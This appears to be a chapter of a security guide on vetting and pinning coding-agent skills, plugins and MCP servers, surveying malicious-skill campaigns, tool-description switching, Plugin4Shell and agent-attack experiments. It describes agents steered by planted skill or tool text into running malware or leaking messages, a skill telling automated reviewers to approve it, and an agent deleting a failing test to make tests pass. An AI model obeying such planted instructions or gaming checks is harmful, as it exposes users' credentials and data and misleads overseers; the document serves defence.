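Comparing two versions of an instruction file shows which words changed, but it is much harder to tell how much the change matters. Madatha's system tries to measure this by dividing the number of distinct words that both versions share by the number that appear in either. It treats a score of 0.80 or more as low risk. If someone adds ten new words to a prompt with 100 distinct words, the score is 100/110, or about 0.91, so a complete malicious instruction could be rated low risk. The score also ignores word order, so changing "Run the tests before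 publishing, never after" to "Run the tests after publishing, never before" gives a perfect score of 1. Madatha has not tested whether the scores predict any change in behaviour.

A human reviewer would catch the reversed sentence. But if Jonas added "Make sure all tests pass before you finish" to the team's file, everyone would approve it. An agent that can't fix a fault might then delete the failing test, which satisfies the instruction but leaves the fault in the software. Whether it does so depends on the model, the task, and the rest of the context, including other instruction files the reviewer never opened. Attackers also exploit this gap between how an instruction reads and what an agent does with it. Pillar's hidden text presented the malicious script as a security requirement, and Forever attributes the success of the Downloads file to its calm, reasonable tone.

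The team therefore has to run the agent as well as read the file. For each change to a prompt or model, it can repeat a fixed set of normal tasks, plus a few with harmless planted instructions, and check what the agent did. The tasks must run many times, because the same prompt can produce different actions. If a new sentence causes trouble in 2% of runs, 20 runs have about a two-in-three chance of showing nothing wrong. It takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once, and those runs cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. Running that many tests costs money and may delay a one-line edit by hours, so a team might keep the long test for agents that can publish software or reach customers' data.

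## Vetting skills, plugins and tool servers before installing them

The invented team's release-notes skill began as a public one that Jonas copied. The team now reviews every change to it, but that does little good if the original was already harmful. A package from a stranger needs to be checked before it first runs, and how to check it depends on what it contains.

### What installation brings in

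A skill's main file, SKILL.md, contains a short description and the instructions. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* that the skill's folder may also hold reference documents and scripts. Red Hat described the parts of a Claude Code plugin in an August 2026 guide for plugin makers.

| Part | When it acts | What it can do |
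|---|---|---|
| Skill instructions | When the agent loads the skill | Direct the agent to use any file or tool it can reach |
| Script | When the agent, a command or a hook runs it | Anything the user's account can do, with no model involved |
| Hook | Automatically, for example at the start of every session | The same as a script, without anyone asking for it |
| Command | When the user calls it | Give the agent a prepared prompt that leads to tool calls or scripts |
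| MCP server settings | When the agent connects to its servers | Start a local program, or connect the agent to a remote service |

According to Red Hat, none of these parts runs in a sandbox in Claude Code, and the user approves them all with a single install command. Codex applies the session's sandbox to plugins. But Vaughan points out in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* that all plugins in a session share the same permissions, so a user can't allow one network access and deny it to another.

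A local MCP server is an ordinary program that runs with the user's permissions and can do harm without involving the model. A remote server has no such access to the machine, so it can only use what the agent sends it and influence the agent through what it returns.

### What registries check

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that became popular in early 2026. In February, after researchers found hundreds of malicious skills there, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would scan every skill published on ClawHub. ESET, an antivirus company, still considers the submission standards of popular skill repositories fairly low.

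Vercel's registry skills.sh shows the results of outside audits. Its page for *virustotal-automation* (2026), for example, shows a pass from the security company Socket, which checked for malicious behaviour, exposed credentials, obfuscated code and suspicious patterns. The audit covers one version of the skill, from February. Another marketplace, SkillsMP, lists more than 631,000 skills and requires no security review, according to *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

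Red Hat reports that Claude Code's marketplace has no central vetting or code signing. A user who installs a plugin gets whatever is on the default branch of its repository at that moment.

The MCP Registry, which the protocol's maintainers opened as a preview in September 2025, lists servers but doesn't store their code. At its launch, publishers had to prove they controlled the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name. The maintainers left scanning for malicious code to the package registries and companies that build on the list.

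OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, published the Agent Plugins 1.0 specification on 6 August 2026. It defines a common format for bundling skills and MCP server settings, so one plugin can work in several agents. This may make plugins easier to share, but it does not make them easier to trust, as Vaughan finds no signing, hash pinning or provenance attestation for skill files in the specification.

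### Descriptions and names

Even an unused tool's description reaches the model. For instance, a calendar tool's description could contain advice on how to send e-mail. If the model follows that advice, the log shows a call to the e-mail tool but none to the calendar tool, and an approval prompt for calendar calls would never appear. A reviewer therefore has to read the description of every tool on a server, including tools the team doesn't plan to use.

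Descriptions also affect which skill the agent picks. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) models a system in which the agent chooses from names, descriptions and declared permissions, without seeing the instructions it will then follow. A publisher can invent a recommendation or falsely claim that a skill works only on local files, and can sign a description containing either claim.

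Names mislead people in the same way. The security firm Koi Security found 29 malicious skills on ClawHub whose names imitated ClawHub's own command-line tool. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one that posed as the official tool. That skill was gone from ClawHub by 3 February, but Snyk found a variant with a slightly different name that already had nearly 100 installs.

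A publisher's name in front of the package name should help, if the registry verifies it. ClawHub's documentation says this prefix should match the plugin's owner, but *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 23 plugins with the prefix @openclaw or @clawhub belonged to unrelated accounts. Manifold Security, which found them, read all 23 and saw no malicious code, but an attacker could have exploited the same failure in ClawHub's ownership check.

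TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes documentation files on 120 web domains that referred to names nobody had registered. An attacker who registers one of these names can choose what an agent installs when it follows the documentation.

### How many skills are malicious

A skill is malicious if its maker built it to harm the user. Many more skills have a risky feature, such as broad access or a password left in the code, but show no sign of bad intent. Published counts differ enormously, partly because they mix malicious skills with risky ones.

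Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub around the start of February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones. According to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, 335 of these belonged to a single campaign. Koi later counted 824 malicious skills, when the registry had grown to more than 10,700. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* found that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first week of February were malicious.

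Researchers at Snyk, which sells code-security tools, examined 3,984 skills from several marketplaces and confirmed 76 malicious payloads (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*). But the headline of Snyk's announcement (Snyk, 2026) put the number of malicious payloads at 1,467. That is 37% of the skills examined, so it probably counts every skill with any security flaw.

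The share of malicious skills is much lower in larger collections. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues that tested the behaviour of 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that ESET examined 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and that the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 over that period.

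The highest share of malicious skills comes from VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026), which classed 6,637 of 35,878 skills as malicious. The sample is not random because it contains only skills that people had submitted to VirusTotal.

| Who counted | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, early February | All 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 12% |
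| Koi Security, later | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | Under 8% |
| Bitdefender, early February | OpenClaw skills | Share only | About 17% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February | 3,984 from major marketplaces | 76 payloads | At most 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from community registries | 157 | 0.16% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | 900,000 from public repositories | Over 3,000 | 0.3% |
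| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 submitted for scanning | 6,637 | 18% |

A randomly chosen public skill therefore probably has well under a 1% chance of being malicious, but few people choose at random. The 341 malicious skills Koi Security identified included 111 cryptocurrency tools and 34 bots for a betting site, so someone searching for those in February was much more likely to find a malicious one.

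Skills with risky features are far more common than skills confirmed to be malicious. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, about seven times the share with a confirmed malicious payload. ESET considered more than 25,000 skills suspicious, compared with the 3,000 it blocked.

Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace, shows that risky features deserve attention even when nobody has accused the plugin's maker of bad intent. It read rule files from the project folder and passed them to the model as trusted instructions, so anyone who could plant a file in a repository could steer the agent of any Hookify user who opened that repository. Red Hat reports that Pluto Security tried five such files with Claude Opus 4.6, and all five made the model leak secrets. Anthropic replied that the plugin worked as designed, because the user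 had chosen to trust the folder.

### Cloned skills with 1.7 million installs

On 2 July 2026, someone created a GitHub organisation with the same name as the makers of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, except for "get" added at the front. They copied the whole project, including its useful skills, and by 5 July skills.sh listed the copies. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that these skills were harmless until 11 July, when the attacker added a setup document that led agents to run malware. The malware collected passwords and keys for cloud services, databases and code repositories.

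The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. They sent the agent to the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so a reviewer who read just the main file would have found nothing wrong.

The skills stayed available for another three weeks and repeatedly appeared among the site's trending skills. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, noticed them on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The same attacker had also published two malicious Python packages in July. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, which suggests that people watch ordinary package registries much more closely than skills.

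By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family. Zenity stresses that these are not unique users and that it doesn't know how many people the malware harmed. The true number of installations may also be far lower, because skills.sh may count each installation of the repository once for every skill in it. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six listed skills together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Several skills later showed close to 300,000 each, so 300,000 may be a better estimate. Many of those could be automated or repeat installs, and an agent that never opened the setup document may not have run the malware.

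Besides the campaign, Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty packages that reserved names for possible later use, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

### Fake MCP servers on GitHub

The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (3 December 2026) describes two servers that posed as helpers for the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. On Windows, they installed one program that stole data and another that replaced copied wallet addresses with the attackers' own.

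Apiiro, the security firm that investigated, found that the malware started before the agent's first tool call. It therefore didn't need to deceive the model, and a user who reviewed each call before approving it would have been too late to stop it. Scanners that monitor package registries missed the malware because users had to copy the server's code directly from GitHub.

The attackers had worked to make their repositories look popular. One of the repositories came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches a developer might make. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or commented on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts, and a bot had written more than 99% of the code changes.

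Apiiro traced about $49,900 in payments to the attackers' addresses. The Hacker News notes that this is money received, which may not equal the victims' losses, and that Apiiro did not publish the number of victims.

### What agents do with a harmful skill

The agent itself might notice that a skill is harmful, but two experiments suggest that nobody should depend on it.

Yang and colleagues took 471 commands from a library of known attack behaviours and had each of six language models disguise every command as routine work, producing 2,826 skill files. They placed each file in a project and asked two coding agents to build a simple web app there. Both agents could act without approval and had two minutes. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the command or stated that it would.

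Gemini CLI, running gemini-3-flash, failed this test in about 96% of runs, and Qwen Code, running qwen3-coder-plus, in 72 to 74%. The gap between the two agents was widest for commands that sent data out, where Gemini CLI failed 95.5% of the time and Qwen Code 38.5%. The agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 2% of all 5,629 completed runs. In most of the other harmless runs, the agent just happened to overlook the step or mention it without committing to run it.

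The Qwen figure is less certain than its narrow range suggests. Three small language models judged the logs, and on Qwen's runs they agreed with one another no more than expected by chance, although the final labels matched a blind human check well. Yang and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they tried only one simple disguise. But the request told the agents to look through the project for available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking, which made the attack easier than it would be in a supervised session.

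In April, Qu and colleagues tested 1,070 harmful skills on eight combinations of agent and model. They separated cases where the agent only wrote harmful code from those where it also ran the code.

| Agent | Model | Wrote or ran harmful code | Ran it | Technical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
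| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The percentages include runs that crashed, which makes two combinations look safer than they were. If we count only the runs that worked, MiniMax-M2.5 on OpenHands ran the harmful code 72% of the time, and GPT-5.4 on Codex about 10%.

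The same model was safer in Claude Code, which reviews permissions, than in OpenHands, which relied on the model's own judgement. In Qu and colleagues' table, Sonnet ran harmful code 25 times in Claude Code and 115 times in OpenHands. They argue that permission review is almost redundant for a well-trained model, because only five skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands, but the difference in harmful runs suggests that it still matters.

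Gemini CLI's failure rate was about 96% in one experiment and 4% in the other (14% if written code counts). The two experiments used different models, skills, tasks and definitions of success, and vendors have since released newer models, so neither figure is a general failure rate for the agent.

### What scanners detect

Conventional scanners look for known malicious files and suspicious code. They work well on a plugin's scripts and hooks, but VirusTotal found that 62% of the malicious skills in its October analysis contained harmful instructions in plain English and no malicious code. *SkillGate* (2026) points out that tools built to analyse source code let such files through.

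Newer scanners therefore use a language model to read the text. *Code Insight + OpenClaw skill packages* (2026) describes VirusTotal's scanner, which summarises what a package does rather than what it claims to do. Attackers can try to deceive the model too. One skill in the October analysis contained a note telling automated reviewers to approve it.

Few scanner makers publish error rates. In the April experiment, static analysis caught 90.7% of the harmful skills, and 2.5% got past both the analysis and the model's own refusals. If 200 of 10,000 skills were malicious, a scanner with that detection rate would miss about 19, and only about one in 500 of the skills that passed would be harmful. That would be quite useful if attackers didn't adapt, but they can run the same scanner before publishing and change a skill until it passes. The 90.7% figure also doesn't measure false alarms, and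 people stop taking a scanner's warnings seriously when too many are false.

Experience on ClawHub supports this caution. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported more malicious skills there in June, four months after OpenClaw announced the scans. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenClaw itself had warned that the scans can miss some abuse written in natural language.

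The security firm AIR built a fake skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, according to AIR, reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). The skill was harmless, so the scanners weren't necessarily wrong to pass it, but the test shows how widely an unknown publisher's skill can spread after a clean scan.

### A vetting procedure

Suppose Lena wants a plugin that turns customers' bug reports into test cases. It contains a skill, a start-up hook and a local MCP server. She starts by checking the publisher. If the plugin is presented as coming from a known company, she looks for a link to it on that company's own website, because a search result or a familiar prefix proves little. She also checks the account's age and earlier work. The account behind the Paperclip copies had no visible activity before July. She gives almost no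 weight to stars, installs or frequent code changes, because the makers of the fake MCP servers generated stars and code changes in bulk.

Next she finds out exactly which files the installer will download, because they may not match the public source code. In one of the malicious Python packages, Zenity found that the visible source was a decoy and that the attacker had uploaded the published files separately. Lena therefore downloads the package without running it and keeps its hash so the team can later confirm that it is using the version it approved.

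She then lists the access the plugin requests and compares it with what the job requires. Writing test cases requires the bug report and the project's test folder, but not her home folder, cloud credentials or a connection to an unknown server. The hook needs a particularly good reason because it would run in every session, even when no one was writing tests.

Lena now reads every file, including the reference documents and all the tool descriptions. Red Hat suggests looking for four things:

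- instructions to read files that have nothing to do with the task
- any way for data to leave the machine, including "checking for updates" or "validating" something remotely
- wording that puts a step ahead of the user's request or tells the agent not to mention it
- harmful steps in places that people skim, such as setup sections and examples

Legitimate skills contain some of these too, so she has to judge whether each one fits the plugin's purpose. Reading the files is effective because, as VirusTotal found, the harmful text in most malicious skills is visible. Only 90 of the 6,637 hid it: 56 after a long run of blank lines, 28 in comments that web pages don't display, and six with invisible characters. Lena therefore reads the raw files to the end instead of the formatted version on the registry's page.

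She runs the automated scan after the reading, so that a passing result doesn't make her read less carefully. If the scan gives a warning, she stops and investigates, and a clean result only means that she can go on to the trial.

For the trial, she installs the plugin on a disposable machine with no real credentials, a few fake ones and a copy of the project without customer data. She records which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. She starts recording before she starts the agent so that she doesn't miss a server that acts immediately. She tries every function, including setup, because the Paperclip copies did nothing unusual until an agent followed the setup instructions. A trial can still miss code that waits for a certain date or kind of machine.

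Lena finds nothing malicious, but the MCP server contacts its maker's website and the hook sends usage statistics. Both behaviors may be harmless, but neither helps write test cases. She copies the skill's two pages of instructions into the team's repository, asks Karim to review them, and leaves out the hook and the server.

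## Checking that the reviewed version is the one that runs

Lena's two pages of instructions will stay as she read them, because the team keeps its own copy and reviews every edit. But the tracker company can reword the issue-tracker server's tool descriptions at any time, so by December the agent may be reading different descriptions from the ones Ruth read on 2 November.

### Changes after approval

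In 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed how an attacker could use this gap. As the NSA describes it, an agent was connected to a trusted MCP server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages through the trusted server, without notifying the user or asking for approval. The malicious server sent a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one only after its second use.

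A reviewer who read the description on the first day and tried the tool once would have found nothing wrong. The demonstration shows that a server can change its description after approval, and that text from one server can misdirect how an agent uses another. Because it was a test by researchers, it doesn't show how often such an attack succeeds or whether criminals have used it. The NSA adds that servers often receive small improvements in the background, so users may not notice a harmful change among the ordinary ones.

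The fake skill that AIR spread in June 2026 got past reviewers without any change to the file they had read. The skill offered to design a web page for the user's brand and sent the agent to a link for online documentation on the design tool it needed. AIR controlled the linked site and replaced its text after the scanners had cleared the skill.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) retraced the case from public GitHub records, including the request to add the skill and the review it received. Hoppe points out that a careful author might write any of the file's instructions for a new tool. To notice the problem, a reviewer had to know the real tool's web address. The file was still available on 23 September, three months after AIR published its account.

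Those records confirm how the skill got through review, but the figure of 26,000 agents comes from AIR, which sells protection against such skills. AIR wrote in its September report, *Plugin4Shell*, that it had "seized control" of the agents. That is a strong phrase for a test that, according to Constantin, collected only users' e-mail addresses. Still, a real attacker would have asked for more than addresses, and whoever controls the linked page can change the instructions again.

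A later version of a skill can also differ from the one a team approved. Badhe and colleagues point out that it inherits the trust that earlier versions earned, even if it has new permissions, instructions, tools or dependencies, or a new publisher. AIR also reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

### Pinning a tool definition

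A stored hash would have exposed the WhatsApp switch, if the agent's software had compared it with each description it received. Suppose the issue tracker offers a tool that the invented team's nightly job uses. Its definition, as Ruth approved it, is:

```
{"description":"Returns the titles of closed issues.",
 "inputSchema":{"properties":{"day":{"type":"string"}},"type":"object"},
 "name":"closed_issues"}
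```

The check then works as follows (the hashes are invented and shortened; a real one from the common SHA-256 method has 64 characters):

1. A program puts the definition into a standard form. The server might send the same fields in a different order or with different spacing, which would change the hash but not the meaning. The program therefore sorts the field names alphabetically and removes the spaces and line breaks between fields. It leaves the text inside the quotation marks exactly as it is, including any hidden characters, because the model will read that text.
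2. The program hashes the result and gets 3fd2….
3. It stores this hash where the agent can't write, along with the full text, the date and Ruth's name.
4. Whenever the server sends the definition again, the program repeats the first two steps and compares the hashes before the text reaches the model.
5. One day the tracker company changes "titles" to "contents". The new hash is a90c…, which doesn't match, so the program blocks the tool.
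6. Ruth sees the old and new texts side by side. If she approves the new one, its hash replaces the old one.

The hash shows only that something changed. Ruth has to recognize how much this one word matters, because the nightly job is allowed to read only issue titles, and "contents" would bring in everything customers write. She might approve the change for developers' sessions and refuse it for the nightly job.

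The program has to hash everything the model receives about a tool, including the description of each input, and treat a tool with no stored hash as changed. The WhatsApp demonstration shows that checking only at installation isn't enough. If the agent's software caches the tool list, the check has to run whenever that list is refreshed.

For a plugin or skill on the team's own machine, the program can hash every file just before the agent loads it, and stop if any file has been changed, added or removed. This would have protected users who pinned the Paperclip copies while those were still harmless. It would not have helped against AIR's skill, because the skill's own files stayed the same. The team would have had to copy the linked page into its repository and hash that too, or prevent the agent from opening the link.

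Pinning also affects local and remote components differently. If the maker of the database server publishes a suspicious update, Karim can keep running version 1.8.0. Ruth can't keep the tracker company's old server running, so if she rejects the change, the team loses the tool. Her program could keep showing the model the approved description, but that text might no longer match what the tool does.

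OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden npm plugin and hook install integrity flow* describes a similar check for plugins and hooks. If OpenClaw has a stored hash and the newly downloaded package doesn't match it, OpenClaw prints a warning and asks the user to confirm. A command-line option skips the confirmation in automated runs. In a job like the team's nightly release, that option would let the changed package through, so it would be safer for the job to fail.

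### What signatures and attestations prove

Ruth can use her stored hash to confirm that a text is the one she read, but she needs signatures and attestations to check who wrote it or how a package was made.

To sign a file, the publisher hashes it and uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. Someone who steals the private key can produce equally valid signatures. Old signatures also stay valid. Badhe and colleagues describe an attack in which someone replaces a repaired skill with an earlier signed version that still has the flaw, so the installer has to check the version as well as the signature.

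MCP connections usually have weaker protection. According to the NSA, the protocol relies on TLS, the encryption used for secure websites, and can't itself verify whether a message is intact. TLS shows that a message arrived unaltered from the server at the other end of the connection. The NSA suggests adding a signature and an expiry time to sensitive messages so that the recipient can reject altered or repeated ones. That would not have helped in the WhatsApp case, because the malicious server's operator would have signed the harmful description too.

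A transparency log is a public list of signatures or similar records, designed so that nobody can secretly remove or alter an entry. The operator regularly publishes a hash of the whole list, which would change if any old entry changed. An entry proves that somebody had recorded the signature by a certain time. It doesn't prove that the signature was authorised, but the publisher can search the log for releases it never made. Sigstore, a free signing service, ties each signature to an identity such as an e-mail account or an automated workflow, and records it in such a log.

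How much a provenance attestation proves depends on who produced it and how well they protected the signing key. SLSA sets three levels for this:

| SLSA build level | What it requires | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance statement, which may be unsigned | How the maker says the package was built |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the statement | That service reported building this package from the stated source, and nobody has altered the package since |
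| 3 | Also, separation between builds, and a signing key that the build's own steps can't reach | The same, with strong protection against forgery by another build or by a step in this one |

Because SLSA doesn't cover whether the source is harmless, a Level 3 attestation for the Amazon Q release with the planted prompt would have been accurate.

Attestations aren't available for every package, either. GitHub (2025), which owns npm, says npm can't provide provenance for packages built from private repositories. Some agent makers have adopted attested releases, including the maker of Cline, another coding agent. But the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, says the safest choice for many projects is to publish from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor login, because automated pipelines have more hidden parts that can go wrong. A project that follows this advice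 gives up the signed statement from a hosted build service.

Even when every check succeeds, the text may be unsafe for a model to read. Badhe and colleagues point out that bills of materials, SLSA and Sigstore can be used to verify a skill package, but not to determine what its descriptions mean or how a model will interpret them. AIR could have given its test skill a valid signature, a log entry and a Level 3 attestation without making any false statements.

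### Plugin4Shell

A pin is useful only if a program compares it with what arrived. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had all skipped that comparison when installing plugins. AIR called the flaw Plugin4Shell.

A plugin marketplace lists where to fetch each plugin, often from a Git repository. An entry can pin the plugin to one commit, which is a saved state of the repository that Git identifies by a 40-character hash. The agents asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked what they received. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Git looks up branch names as well as hashes, and chooses the branch if the requested text matches both. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit this to deliver different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.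 Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw with the same result.

The attacker could be a dishonest plugin author, someone who stole a maintainer's account, or a new owner of the repository. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest and its review thorough, and the user didn't have to do anything that day. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a plugin that someone had installed months earlier.

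The fix is one extra line of code that checks which commit is in the folder and stops the installation if it isn't the pinned one. AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September, and Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.146.0* (2026) gives the date of the Codex release.

| Agent | Fixed version | Vendor's response |
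|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, but its release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0, 29 July | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported by 27 September | Digital Matters found no changelog entry for such a check; GitHub's documentation for the command-line version still described pinned plugins as protected from branch changes |
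| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product and would not fix it |

By 18 September none of the four vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. Digital Matters also checked and found no advisory. The public evidence for the Claude Code fix is therefore AIR's report of what Anthropic told it.

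AIR's own report suggests a narrower problem than its headline, which puts the number of affected agents in the millions. GitHub rejects the kind of branch name that the attack needed in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, so plugins hosted on GitHub were apparently safe from this attack in those three agents, though not in Gemini CLI. AIR objects that a marketplace can't rely on this without banning other hosts that the agents officially support. That is a good reason to fix the agents, but the number of people at risk depends on how many used plugins from those other hosts.

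Digital Matters recommends that users of an agent with the flaw limit who may add plugin sources and find out which repositories their pins point to. Trent advises turning off automatic updates wherever an agent doesn't fully verify what it installs.

Ordinary build systems have had trouble with pinned commits too. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that attackers disguised malicious commits by exploiting gaps in how GitHub Actions workflows trust pins. GitHub's new workflow lockfiles still don't establish where a commit came from. A correctly checked hash identifies only the code, so somebody still has to confirm that the code belongs to the project they meant to trust.

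### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

Trusted Publishing lets a project release packages on npm without storing a password or long-lived key. The maintainer registers a GitHub account, a repository and a workflow file in the package's settings. When that workflow runs, it authenticates with short-lived, signed tokens, and npm rejects automated releases from anywhere else. Datadog Security Labs describes the setting as a policy on who may publish what and from where.

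npm identified the repository by name. A name on GitHub can become available again after its owner gives it up, and someone else can then register it. Each repository also has a permanent ID that a new owner can't take over, but npm's trust was not tied to that ID. An attacker who obtained an abandoned name could therefore have published new versions of the package without stealing any credentials.

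Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, cites the security firm Bloom's own figures of more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem. Bloom also says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of these packages, which was vulnerable but not necessarily malicious.

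GitHub already knew about this kind of weakness. In April it had added permanent IDs to the tokens that workflows in new repositories use to log in to cloud services, so that a new owner of a recycled name could not inherit the old owner's access (GitHub, 2026). npm remained exposed to much the same problem for another five months.

A team that had pinned a package by hash would have kept the version it reviewed, even if an attacker had taken over the name and published a new version. If the team had relied on provenance instead, it might have accepted the new version, because the package would have come from a repository with the registered name.

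Permanent IDs don't help when the attacker gets into the right repository. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes a worm (a self-spreading program) that used stolen credentials to publish malicious npm packages. Every malicious version had valid provenance, because the registered project's own workflow had built it. The article recommends filling in an optional setting that names the environment a release must come from, which many maintainers leave blank. The maintainer also has to restrict that environment on GitHub to the release branch, or anyone who can start the workflow from another branch can still publish.

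### Missed fixes and too many approvals

Pinning blocks fixes as well as harmful changes. The NSA cites a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, that let attackers run code on the user's machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed it, so a team that pinned 0.14.0 and never updated it would still be exposed.

A team that watches for security fixes can still miss one if the vendor doesn't announce it. Anthropic's release notes left out the Plugin4Shell fix, so anyone who updated Claude Code only for announced security fixes could have remained vulnerable for three months, until AIR published its report. The NSA recommends following CVE listings, vendors' advisories and public issue trackers, but when the report came out, the flaw still had no CVE listing or vendor advisory.

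This is a good reason to keep the agent program itself fairly current, even when the release notes seem unimportant, but the Amazon Q case is a reason not to install every release within the hour. Waiting a few days is a reasonable compromise for routine updates, because other people may find a malicious release in the meantime. That delay would have kept out the Paperclip attacker's Python packages, which researchers found within hours, but not the skills, which went unnoticed for weeks. To catch those, somebody would have had to read the changes.

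But people can't read everything carefully. Bloom's figures suggest that agents install up to about 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, which would mean up to about 16 approval requests every working day. Most developers would probably start clicking "yes" without reading, so the approvals would add delay but little security. An approval step is useful only if there are few enough requests for someone to examine each one.

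The team can reduce the number by hiding tools it doesn't use from the model, since a description that never reaches the context needs no fresh approval. It can also review routine changes together. Ruth and her colleagues might settle on these rules:

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| Fix for a known security flaw | Ruth tests and installs it the same day |
| Routine update to the coding agent or a package | It waits five days, then goes into a weekly batch |
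| New wording in a tool description | The tool stays blocked until someone has compared the texts |
| New tool, permission or outside link | Two people review it |
| Any mismatch during the nightly job | The job stops and keeps the previous release |

The rule for tool descriptions will cause the most annoyance, because the tracker company may correct a spelling mistake and leave four developers without a tool until one of them reviews the change. The team could let a program approve small edits automatically, but the change from "titles" to "contents" was also a small edit, so the program could have approved it.

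## Connecting agents to tools over the Model Context Protocol

The invented team can block a reworded tool description only after the agent's software has fetched the new wording. MCP specifies when the software fetches that wording, how it calls a tool and how a server can check who is making a request. The protocol's maintainers published a major revision on 28 July 2026 that closed several gaps and left others for the people who build and run the software to address.

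### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the program the user works with, such as Claude Code or Cursor. For each MCP server, it creates a component called a client, which handles only that connection. The invented team's coding agent has one client for the issue tracker and another for the test database, so the tracker company doesn't receive the database's messages. *MCP Architecture*, an unofficial guide on modelcontextprotocol.info, explains that the host controls what each server can see. This separation is weaker than it looks because the model reads text from both servers, and the WhatsApp demonstration exploited this weakness.

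Model Context Protocol (2026) defines two standard transports. With stdio, which is local, the client starts the server as a subprocess and they exchange messages, one per line. With Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message as a web request to a single address. A local server normally serves one client and takes its credentials from the machine it runs on. A remote server may serve thousands of clients, so it needs a login to tell them apart.

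To find out what a server offers, the client sends a `tools/list` request and gets back the tool descriptions, which the host gives to the model. If the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request. Here is how the team's nightly job might call the `closed_issues` tool, without some routine headers:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
Mcp-Method: tools/call
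Mcp-Name: closed_issues
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc":"2.0", "id":7, "method":"tools/call",
 "params":{
   "name":"closed_issues",
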